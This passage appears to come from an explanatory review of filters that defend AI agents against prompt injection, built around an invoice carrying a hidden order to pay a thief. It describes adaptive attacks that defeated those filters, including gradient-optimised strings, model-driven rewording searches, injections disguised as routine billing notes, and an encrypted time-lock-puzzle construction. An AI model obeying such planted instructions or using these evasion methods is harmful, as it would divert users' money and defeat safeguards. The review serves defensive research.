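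One of the two simpler filters deleted sentences and paragraphs that matched a list of keywords and patterns. The other applied Protect AI's DeBERTa classifier to each sentence or paragraph and deleted those it labelled as injections. The table gives averages over all 17 types and six open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Filter | Answers that followed the instruction | Clean text kept |
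|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | Not applicable |
| Keyword rules | 12.6% | 100.0% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 22.0% | 93.0% |
| PromptArmor | 66.3% | 98.4% |

PromptArmor helped most with the two Gemma models, roughly halving the share of answers that followed the instruction. With Qwen3 32B, the share fell only from 92% to 80%. The amount of clean text that PromptArmor kept also varied between models, which suggests that each model acted as its own guard. If so, guard size alone cannot explain the poor result, because Qwen3 32B was an excellent guard in Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo. The kind of instruction is a more likely reason, since a guard can easily recognise an order to send money to a stranger as an attack, but a rule that answers should begin with a certain phrase looks harmless.

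Keyword rules suited this test because the instructions came from fixed templates, and the same researchers chose the patterns. The rules did worst when an instruction was spread over several lines, only some of which matched. The perfect score for keeping clean text was measured on scientific papers and patient records, but an invoice may contain many more sentences that look like instructions. Most of the clean text that the classifier deleted was technical.

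### Cleaning tool descriptions

Agents also read tool descriptions, which outside companies may have written. A malicious description of a payment tool might claim that regulations require the agent to first send all money to a certain account. In *VIGIL*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a defence that includes a language model for cleaning such descriptions.

The cleaner keeps sentences that state what the tool does and the structured notes on its inputs, outputs and errors. It deletes any sentence that contains a command, a recommendation or words such as "must" and "should". It also deletes claims that a system is locked or unavailable, appeals to urgency, suggested input values, multi-step procedures, and any borderline sentences.

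Such strict rules are more practical for tool descriptions than for invoices, since a description rarely needs to contain instructions. But they would also remove instructions that a legitimate tool may need, such as one telling the agent to log in first.

Lin and colleagues built 959 attacks that use tool descriptions, results or error messages. VIGIL as a whole cut attack success from 74% to 8% with Qwen3-max and from 59% to 12% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Utility without attacks fell from 80% to 74% with Qwen3-max, but from 65% to 41% with Gemini.

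VIGIL has five parts, including the cleaner and a check of each planned action against the user's request. When the researchers switched off only the cleaner, attack success with Qwen3-max rose from 8% to 24% for malicious tools and from 0.3% to 12% for AgentDojo's ordinary injections in emails and files. Switching off only the action check raised the rates to 45% and 7%, so the action check contributed more against malicious tools and the cleaner more against injections in ordinary content.

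VIGIL was weakest against tools that only advertised attractive features, which succeeded in 24% of cases with Qwen3-max and 38% with Gemini. One such tool was described as reading and paying a bill in a single step, but it secretly sent 5% of the amount to the attacker. A plain statement of what a tool supposedly does contains nothing for the cleaner's rules to delete. Lin and colleagues also note that exploring and checking many possible actions can take a lot of computing power, though in their tests the overhead levelled off as VIGIL reused plans it had already checked.

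### Cleaning only when a document drives the action

A filter that rewrites everything spends most of its effort on harmless text and risks damaging it. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, wait until the agent proposes an action that could do harm, such as sending a message or making a payment. They then estimate how much the user's request and each tool result contributed to that choice. For each part X of the agent's context:

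*influence(X) = [log P(action | whole context) − log P(action | context without X)] ÷ length of the action in tokens*

P is the probability that a model produces the proposed action. If removing X makes the action much less likely, X has a high influence. CausalArmor flags a tool result when:

*influence(tool result) > influence(user's request) − τ*

The margin τ is zero by default, so CausalArmor flags a tool result only if that result had more influence than the request. Raising τ makes it flag more results, until it cleans all of them.

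Suppose the agent has read version B, with its order in white text, and proposes to pay the thief. For illustration, say the payment's average log-probability per token is −0.1 with the whole context, −0.3 without the user's request and −3.1 without the invoice. The request's influence is then 0.2 and the invoice's is 3.0, so CausalArmor flags the invoice. A language model rewrites the invoice, using the user's request and the description of the payment tool to decide what to remove. CausalArmor also hides the agent's reasoning from after it read the invoice, because it may repeat the thief's order. The agent then chooses its action again.

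Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed for this calculation, so Kim and colleagues estimated them with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the text. Averaged over their AgentDojo tests with two Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4, attack success was 0.29% and clean utility was 75%. When they did not hide the earlier reasoning, attack success rose to 1.75%.

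The researchers also tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, a benchmark in which an attacking model reads the conversation and tailors its injections to it. In 115 online-shopping tasks with Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor cut attack success from 89% to 4%, while clean utility fell from 74% to 71%. When there was no attack, the agent took 1.38 times as long with CausalArmor as with no defence. PIGuard was faster, at 1.16 times, and cut attack success to 6%, but clean utility fell to 55%.

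Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the risk:

*P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)*

Here, T is the number of steps in the task and M is the number of harmful actions available. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action to a harmful one when it sees no untrusted text, and γ measures how much more the cleaned text supports the right action than a harmful one. With ten steps, five harmful actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.2%. With β + γ = 3, the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Because γ is positive only if the rewritten text no longer favours the attacker, the formula assumes that cleaning works and cannot show that the rewriting model will resist an injection.

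An attacker might avoid detection by spreading an instruction over several documents, so that no single one has much influence on the agent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this risk and advise against using CausalArmor as the only defence. A legitimate invoice may also trigger a false alarm, because it supplies the account number and so may well have more influence than the user's request. Benchmarks contain few such tasks, so they probably understate this problem. A false alarm would cause some delay and give the rewriting model a chance to damage the invoice.

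### What the agent would receive

Suppose the text extracted from version B contains the supplier's account number, the amount due, a request to pay within 30 days and the hidden order to pay a different account. The table shows what each system would probably return, based on its design rather than on a test.

| System | Probable result for version B | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | A new copy of the invoice without the hidden order | It keeps the order because it concerns payment, as the user's request does |
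| PromptArmor | The original text with the hidden order cut out | The guard reports no injection, or quotes the order too inaccurately for the program to find it |
| SIC | A copy without the hidden order, and probably without the request to pay within 30 days | The agent halts, or doesn't pay because the request is gone |
| VIGIL's rules for tool descriptions | A text without the hidden order or the payment request | The account number and amount also disappear, because the rules forbid suggested values |
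| CausalArmor | The original invoice at first, then a rewritten one if the agent tries to pay the thief | The rewriting model obeys the hidden order or leaves it in place |

DataFilter failed in the way listed during an AgentDojo test. The user asked the agent to pay a bill that contained an injected order to transfer $30,000 to another account, and DataFilter left the order in. Wang and colleagues explain that the order looked too much like genuine billing content. In another task, the filter wrongly removed cooking steps from a recipe because they were phrased as commands.

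Version C, with its false notice of new bank details, would probably pass through DataFilter, PromptArmor and SIC with the thief's account number intact. CausalArmor might flag the invoice because it influences the payment, but its rewriting model could not identify the account's owner either.

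## Tests with attackers who adapt to the filter

An attacker whose fake invoice fails can reword it and send another. Tests with fixed attacks leave this out, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests give a false sense of security. Public collections of attacks are small, and a filter can score well just by recognising texts similar to its training data. In most uses of machine learning, this is still somewhat useful because new cases resemble old ones, but attackers deliberately look for cases that don't.

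In earlier image recognition research, simple attacks repeatedly broke new defences soon after publication. According to *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), the same thing is happening with prompt injection, and the developers of several defences ran no adaptive tests. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends optimising the attack while the defence is running, so that the attack can exploit the defence's weaknesses.

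### How an adaptive test works

Most adaptive attacks repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose: the attacker writes one or more candidate injections.
2. Score: the attacker runs them against the filter and the agent, and rates how close each came to success.
3. Select: the attacker keeps the most promising ones.
4. Revise: the attacker uses the results to write new candidates, and the loop starts again.

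People can do all of this by hand. A language model can also propose rewordings based on the results of earlier attempts, or researchers can train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for injections that work. A fourth method uses gradients, which show how small changes to a text would affect a model's output.

The results depend on what the attacker can observe, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its internal values, and can calculate gradients. At the next level, the attacker can only submit texts, but sees the model's numerical scores as well as its answers. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final output.

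An attacker who emails an invoice to a company usually learns even less, perhaps only whether the company pays it. However, anyone can download Prompt Guard, PIGuard or Protect AI's detector and test invoices on it. The attacker then sees every score, but still doesn't know which filter the company uses.

### The effect of repetition

Suppose 1% of injected invoices get past the filter and fool the agent. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

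*P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^n*

If a filter lets through 1% of malicious invoices and each attempt is independent, a thief who sends 100 has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one through. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%. If the filter let through only 0.1%, the chance would fall to about 10% over 100 attempts, but it would be 63% again over 1,000. Sending invoices costs almost nothing, so even a tenfold improvement in the filter may not deter a patient thief.

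Real attempts are not independent. A classifier gives the same text the same score, so resending a blocked invoice achieves nothing, and slightly reworded versions tend to fail too. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every text has a 1% chance, or that one text in 100 always works and the rest never do, however often the attacker resends them.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies the failures makes better attempts later. The defender can adapt too, for example by blocking a supplier after several flagged invoices. The formula therefore can't predict how long a particular filter will last, but it does show why a low success rate per attempt is not enough.

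### Attackers who know how the filter works

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, gave their attacker white-box access. They attached a string of characters to each injection and used gradients to improve it. Against a detector, the string had to do two things, which they expressed as a weighted sum to minimise:

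*α × error in making the agent obey + (1 − α) × error in making the detector pass the text*

Protect AI's detector splits text into tokens differently from the agents' models, so for this detector the researchers alternated between the two aims instead of adding them. The detector flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the optimised ones aimed at one agent and 10% of those aimed at the other.

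When a language model paraphrased each injection before an agent based on Llama 3 read it, attack strings designed without accounting for this step succeeded 8% of the time. Adding a second string that caused the paraphrasing model to reproduce the attack raised the success rate to 54%. The researchers tested eight defences in all, and adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against each.

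These results are a worst case for small, old models. Both agents used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test had 100 cases. The attacker needed access to the model's internal values, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their leading commercial models.

#### A search guided by the filter's scores

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked 12 defences, four of them filters that classify text. In their main attack on these filters, Gemini 2.5 Pro read earlier attempts and wrote eight new ones per round. Another model rated each attempt from 1 to 10. The attacker also received the filter's confidence score and was told whether it had flagged the text, which gave the attacker much more information about the system than an outsider would have.

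The table shows two of the four agent models. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard one, and the adaptive search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google.

| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Adaptive search | Clean utility | GPT-5 mini: fixed attack | Adaptive search | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
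| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% | 61% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% | 54% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 mini, so any filter would have had a perfect score with this model. The adaptive search broke three-quarters of the scenarios without a filter and about half with PIGuard. PIGuard gave the most protection with both models, but it almost halved Gemini's clean utility. The figure for Protect AI is higher than for no filter, but this doesn't mean that the filter helped attackers, because the researchers left out attack goals that it had made impossible and results vary from one search to the next.

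Many successful injections looked like routine office notes. One referred to a company policy that required deleting a certain file when rescheduling a meeting. A filter that flagged such notes would also flag many legitimate ones. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

The search used 80 samples from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and workspace environments. Nasr and colleagues left out the banking environment, which they considered less realistic for today's agents, so these figures provide little direct evidence about invoices.

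#### DataSentinel and coding assistants

DataSentinel, which checks whether a text makes a model forget a secret key, seemed better prepared because its developers had trained it against an attacker. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning and gave it the method section of DataSentinel's paper. The user asked for either sentiment classification or spam detection, and the attacker tried to get the other task done instead.

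Early in training, the attacking model wrote simple injections that failed. Midway through, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them. The final attack bypassed DataSentinel in every case, and the target model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as without a defence. One successful injection described spam detection as the main task and the user's question as a useful clue, without ever telling the target model to drop the user's task.

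An attacker may not need to train a model. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, gave AI coding assistants such as Claude Code the code of three defences, DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants found the hidden prompts and assumptions in the code and wrote attacks in ordinary language to exploit them, which raised attack success by up to 50 to 60%. DataSentinel keeps its key secret, but publishing its code reveals how the test works, and a coding assistant can do much of the analysis that once took an expert.

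Knowing the design also helped attackers against MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Nasr and colleagues broke MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker was not told about it. Success rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked, because the attacker could then write instructions that took effect only in the real run.

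#### A contest with 500 people

Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people took part. Participants wrote injections for 40 challenges based on AgentDojo and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They did not know which defence, if any, was in place, but together they beat every challenge.

People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. People collectively succeeded in all of them, and the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search had one run. Three people each attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

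The contest also shows that a low success rate per attempt may offer little protection, since one success was enough to beat the challenge. Against GPT-5 mini at its low reasoning setting, 0.6% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 1.0% with it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 9.3% without it and 23.8% with it. Differences in who took part, and when, probably explain why the rates were higher with the filter, but these figures give no sign that it made it harder for participants to succeed.

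### An attacker who sees only successes

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a less well-informed attacker, who does not know which filter the agent uses or whether it has one. The attacker can't see the agent's replies, only how many times the injection has worked. A thief who redirects payments is in this position, because the thief sees only the payments that arrive.

The attacker also has to write one injection that works across different users' requests. The search starts with a ranking of existing attacks. In each round, Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests why some candidates worked better than others and what kind of defence might be present, then writes a new candidate. The benchmark tests it on all the user requests that would lead an agent to the same document, counts the successes and updates the ranking. The search runs for only six rounds per target.

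The researchers used 389 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo's bank, Slack and travel environments. They ran each classifier on one sentence at a time and removed the sentences it flagged. The table gives attack success rates for three of the agent models they used.

| Filter | GPT-4o mini: fixed | Adaptive | DeepSeek v4 Flash: fixed | Adaptive | GPT-5.4 mini: fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
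| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 22.6% | 16.5% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 21.3% | 16.5% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 4.6% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 2.3% | 14.7% | 0.8% | 4.6% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on all three models, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded against GPT-4o mini. With DataFilter, which uses a language model to rewrite the text, 33.4% succeeded against the same model. DataFilter gave DeepSeek v4 Flash almost no protection, as 14.7% of adaptive attacks succeeded, compared with 16.5% without a filter. However, DataFilter left the agent able to work, while PIGuard cut DeepSeek v4 Flash's utility in the absence of attacks from 89.5% to 45.6%.

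The results are worse in the bank tests, where adaptive search raised attack success against GPT-4o mini with PIGuard from zero to 56.3%. Without a filter, the same search reached 67.4%. One of the successful attacks closely resembles version C of the invoice, which has a visible notice of new bank details. The user asked the agent to pay a bill. PIGuard had removed most of the fixed injection, which addressed the assistant directly. The adaptive injection looked like ordinary billing details, with a small fee, a due date and an updated payment account. PIGuard passed all of it, and the agent paid the attacker.

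#### Tasks that leave more to the document

Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks by how much each one leaves to outside content. In a fully specified task, the user names the action and gives all its details, such as the new address to save. In a param-open task, the user names the action but leaves some details to a document, as in "pay this bill". In an action-open task, the user leaves even the action to the document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

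| Filter, with GPT-4o mini | Fully specified | Details left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| Protect AI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |

The table shows success rates for the adaptive attack. When the user lets a document decide what to do, an attacker can write the malicious action as one more item in that document, so the action no longer looks like an interruption. The column for open actions is the least certain because it covers only 24 pairs from four user tasks. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, the success rates followed the same order in two environments but not in a third. Agents in the third environment followed much the same steps whatever the request, so they probably met the injections equally often.

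Paying an invoice belongs to the middle group, as do 11 of the 16 tasks in AgentDojo's banking suite. If the user types the account number into the request, an attacker has one fewer detail to change, but the agent becomes much less useful.

#### How much the budget matters

Giving the attacker more rounds raised the success rate only slightly. Against GPT-4o mini with PIGuard, it was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. If each round had been an independent attempt with the same chance of success, the later rounds would have added much more. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheaper model, wrote attacks that succeeded 26.2% of the time, almost as often as Gemini's.

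Showing the attacker PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure lowered attack success to 23.4%. The attacking model focused on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent ignored. This suggests that access to scores doesn't by itself explain the much higher success rates in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacker in that paper also had far more queries and could tailor each injection to one user's request.

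The choice of attack matters more. Ma and colleagues gave the same budget to four earlier adaptive attacks, including PISmith's trained attacker and AgentVigil, the tool that PromptArmor's developers had used to test their filter. None of the four succeeded more than 5.7% of the time against DataFilter, while AutoDojo succeeded 33.4% of the time. PISmith improved substantially with the longer training its developers recommend, but AutoDojo still did better against most defences. AgentVigil's low success rate here adds to the doubts about PromptArmor's good result against it.

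### CAD: training a filter to expect rewording

One way to improve a filter is to train it on the kinds of changes that attackers make, as Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) do with CAD (context-aware detection) in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*. CAD also uses the user's request and the rest of the document, while many classifiers use only the sentence itself. This context matters because "transfer the deposit today" may be normal in a landlord's email and suspicious in a restaurant review.

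CAD uses an existing language model to turn text into an embedding, here a list of 1,024 numbers. Let φ be this conversion, *q* the user's request, *s* the whole document and *s(j)* one of its sentences. CAD represents the sentence as:

*x(j) = φ(s(j)) ‖ [φ(q, s) − φ(q, s without s(j))]*

The symbol ‖ means that CAD joins the two lists into one of 2,048 numbers. The part before ‖ represents the sentence alone. To calculate the part in brackets, CAD embeds the request and the whole document together, repeats this without the sentence, and subtracts. The difference shows how much and in what direction the sentence changes the overall meaning. On an invoice, a line with the delivery date might barely change the meaning, while an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger should change it in an unusual way.

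A small neural network then converts these numbers into a probability that the sentence is malicious, and CAD deletes the sentence if the probability exceeds 0.5. Only this network needs training. Liu and colleagues had a language model write documents, user requests and attack goals modelled on examples from AgentDojo's bank, Slack and travel environments, then inserted the attacks at random places.

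#### Comparison with other filters

The researchers tested CAD against AgentDojo's standard fixed attack and AutoDojo's adaptive search in the same three environments and in AgentDyn, which has longer tasks in software development, shopping and daily life. The agent model was GPT-4o mini.

| Filter | AgentDojo: clean utility | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | AgentDyn: clean utility | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
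|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 62.6% | 56.1% | 49.7% | 36.7% | 48.4% | 35.6% |
| DataFilter | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% | 40.0% | 22.4% | 31.8% |
| PromptLocate | 60.5% | 43.8% | 21.0% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 33.6% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 4.2% | 17.8% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.9% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 13.2% |
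| CAD | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 3.5% | 8.6% |

CAD had the lowest adaptive attack success rate of these filters on both benchmarks, and it left the agent more useful than PIGuard or Protect AI did. In the banking tests, only 5.6% of adaptive attacks succeeded, and the agent was as useful in the absence of attacks as it was without a filter. CAD also added almost no delay, while DataFilter more than doubled the running time.

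CAD may perform worse in practice. Its training examples imitated AgentDojo, so AgentDyn is the fairer test, but the result there may be partly due to chance. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.75, which should make CAD delete fewer sentences, clean utility on AgentDyn fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. With only 60 tasks, chance probably inflated the higher figure, since deleting fewer sentences is unlikely to harm the agent's work.

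Two of CAD's three authors also worked on AutoDojo. Nobody has yet reported an attack on CAD that used hundreds of queries or had access to its scores, the conditions under which other filters did worst.

The comparison also included PromptLocate, which its developers had tested only on texts that contained an injection. Here the texts were not preselected in this way, and the agent model was different. The standard attack succeeded in 26.4% of the bank pairs, compared with none in the developers' test.

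#### What adversarial training costs

CAD's score of 8.0% comes from the version trained only on ordinary examples. To prepare it for attackers, Liu and colleagues trained it further on altered injections, a method called adversarial training. The training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on altered and original examples:

*total error = α × error on altered examples + (1 − α) × error on original examples*

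They produced the altered examples in two ways. The first was to change the numbers in CAD's representation directly, rather than the text, by a limited amount in the direction that most increased CAD's error. The result may not match any sentence a person could write. The second was to have DeepSeek v4 Flash paraphrase each injection in seven styles. Both methods produced similar results, although paraphrasing usually preserved slightly more utility. The table shows the results for paraphrasing.

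| α | AgentDojo: clean utility | Adaptive attack | AgentDyn: clean utility | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adversarial training) | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.001 | 58.8% | 8.1% | 27.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

With α at 0.05, no adaptive attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but the agent completed only 41.7% of its tasks, compared with 65.8% without a filter. Liu and colleagues call this loss modest, which seems generous. On AgentDyn, the same setting left the agent almost unable to work. This is probably because paraphrased injections resemble ordinary sentences, so a classifier that learns to catch them also deletes more of the ordinary sentences.

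The best value of α depends on the type of work. In the bank and Slack environments, training against paraphrases cut attack success considerably with little loss of utility, but in software development it reduced utility a lot and added little protection. A company would therefore have to tune CAD on its own documents. CAD also can't remove part of a sentence, so if an attacker works a false account number into the sentence that states the amount due, CAD has to keep or delete the whole sentence.

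Retraining the filter doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can run the same search against the new version. Ma and colleagues consider this hard to overcome for any filter that judges content. The systems that held up best in their tests restrict where the details of an action may come from.

### Why an adaptive attack can score lower

In several rows of these tables, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. With PromptLocate on AgentDojo, the fixed attack succeeded 43.8% of the time and the adaptive one 21.0%. This mostly reflects AutoDojo's rules rather than resistance to adaptive attackers. The search starts with existing attacks, including the fixed one, but has to return a newly written injection even if an old one worked better. Ma and colleagues chose this rule to measure what the new attacks add.

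The new injections also tend to be subtler, which helps them get past a filter that recognises blunt commands. If the filter misses blunt commands anyway, subtlety only makes the agent less likely to obey. A real attacker would use whichever text worked best, so the higher of the two rates is the better estimate of the risk. For PromptLocate in this test, that rate is at least 43.8%.

### What a beatable filter is still worth

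Nasr and colleagues regard filters as useful, though limited, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks, such as copies of published injections. In AutoDojo's tests, PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks. Without PIGuard, those attacks would have succeeded 22.6% of the time against DeepSeek v4 Flash.

Filters can also increase the number of attempts an attack needs. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* needed a median of 13 queries to find its first working injection without a filter, 30 with Protect AI's detector and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate the extra work. An automated attacker can still send 46 queries easily. It is harder if each query is an invoice to a real company, because dozens of rejected invoices from one sender might attract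 attention, but only if someone reads the filter's log.

Whether a filter is worth using depends on how much it impairs ordinary work and how well the model resists attacks without it. In AutoDojo's tests, adaptive attacks against Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 1.8% of cases without a filter and 0.8% with PIGuard, but PIGuard also reduced utility on tasks without attacks from 70.2% to 47.4%.

### Newer agent models

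Most of the evidence against filters comes from older or cheaper agents such as GPT-4o mini, which readily follow injected instructions. Newer models resist more injections without a filter, so attack success rates may be lower even if the filters are no better. The most capable agent in AutoDojo's tests was DeepSeek v4 Pro. Without a filter, the fixed attack succeeded against it in fewer than 10% of cases. PIGuard reduced this to zero, but adaptive attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of all cases and 13.2% of those in the bank. Clean utility also fell with PIGuard, from 89.5% to 54.4%.

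Persistent attackers have also beaten stronger commercial models in other settings. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their default safety settings, revealed all the secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed them after a longer attack. The only defence the attacker didn't beat was ordinary program code that checked the model's answers before delivery, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is better for protecting a known secret than for vetting a payment, because code can search an answer for a password but can't tell from an account number who owns the account.

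*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on Anthropic's coding agent by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger reports that it gets past the agent's safeguards 80% of the time.

A model's apparent resistance can also depend on how hard the attacker tries. Without a filter, AutoDojo's search succeeded in only 2.1% of bank cases against Claude Haiku 4.5. The pooled adaptive attacks in *Render Before Reading* broke nearly all the bank pairs on the same model when it received tool results as text. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a pair counted as broken if any attack in the pool succeeded, but the gap still suggests that testing with only six rounds of rewriting can badly underestimate what a determined attacker could do. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 resisted the same pool much better, but not well enough to be trusted to pay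 invoices from strangers without supervision.

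## Whether instructions can be separated from data

All of these filters assume that a program can tell an instruction from the material around it. Databases can do this, as SQL injection shows. Websites query their databases in SQL, and a careless website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input between two quotation marks. An attacker can type another quotation mark to end the value early, then add a command. The database runs the command because, under SQL's grammar, text after the closing mark is part of the query.

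The same grammar makes a complete fix possible. In a parameterised query, the website sends the database a query with a blank for the value, and sends the visitor's input separately. The database always treats that input as a value, so it can't become a command. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, a decade of break-ins and leaks led to safer defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites.

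English has no such blank. "Please pay within 30 days" is grammatically a command, but on an invoice it also states the payment terms. "Our bank details have changed" is grammatically a statement, yet it changes what a careful reader does next. An attacker can phrase an order as a fact, or the reverse. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

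*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a model cannot prevent every injection if it represents instructions and data in the same way and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof has three parts. The model cannot reliably tell from the shared representation where a word came from. Attention lets untrusted words influence the computation that controls the model's behaviour. Training covers a finite number of wordings, while an attacker can produce an unlimited number. The theorem rules out only perfect prevention, and a model could still resist nearly every attack. The paper compares the problem to buffer overflows, a class of software flaw that programmers contained only after decades of layered defences and a move to safer programming languages.

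### Proofs that a filter can be evaded

A filter is a separate program, so it might be able to tell instructions from data even when the model cannot. Two papers give reasons to doubt this, but both deal with users who want harmful text from a model, not with strangers who plant instructions in an invoice.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A prompt can contain a program, or directions that amount to one, so a filter has no general method for judging what those directions would do. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but virus detection shows that the problem is still hard in practice.

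Glukhov and colleagues' second proof works for texts of limited length, but they state that it applies only to filtering a model's outputs, not its inputs. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter does not know which codes the user can undo. Any harmless-looking output could therefore be a forbidden text in encoded form, so the filter has to allow everything or nothing. The proof also requires a user who wants the forbidden text and can decode it, whereas the user in an injection attack is the victim.

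Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, do cover inputs. They prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The proof builds both an attacker and a model:

1. A language model writes by drawing random numbers and using them to choose among likely next words. The attacker runs an ordinary generator of harmless prompts, but replaces its random numbers with a message that looks random.
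2. The message contains a harmful instruction in encrypted form, together with a puzzle whose solution is the key.
3. The resulting text reads like any other harmless prompt from that generator.
4. The target model works back from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out.

The puzzle is a time-lock puzzle, which takes a set amount of computation to solve but very little to create. Ball and colleagues use this one:

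*solution = r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q*

Here, *p* and *q* are secret prime numbers, *r* is a random number, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times in a row, and cryptographers assume that extra computers do not speed this up. Because the attacker chose the primes, they can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). With the toy primes 7 and 11 and *t* = 10, the exponent shrinks from 1,024 to 4. With full-sized primes and a large *t*, the model has time to finish the squaring but the filter does not. A filter that could recognise the attacker's text anyway could also tell the puzzle from random numbers without solving it, which contradicts the cryptographic assumption.

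Ball and colleagues prove related results for stronger filters and for filters that edit the prompt. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, a filter that cannot break the encryption fails even if it has more computing time than the model. The result for editing filters assumes that the text carries a watermark, or hidden signal, that survives the edits.

The mathematics does not depend on who is harmed, so the prompt could be an invoice and the harmful request an order to pay a thief. The difficulty is the fourth step, because ordinary agents do not look for encrypted messages in a supplier's choice of words. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. If the invoice contained instructions for decoding the message, they would be in plain text and a filter could find them. Similarly, in Graves's tests with invisible characters, models rarely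 followed the hidden instructions until the system prompt explained the code. The assumption about speed does not always hold either, since PromptArmor's guard can be as large as the agent's own model.

The theorem therefore rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't estimate how often PIGuard will fail with GPT-5 mini. The attackers who beat such filters in practice wrote text that looked like routine office notes and needed no cryptography.

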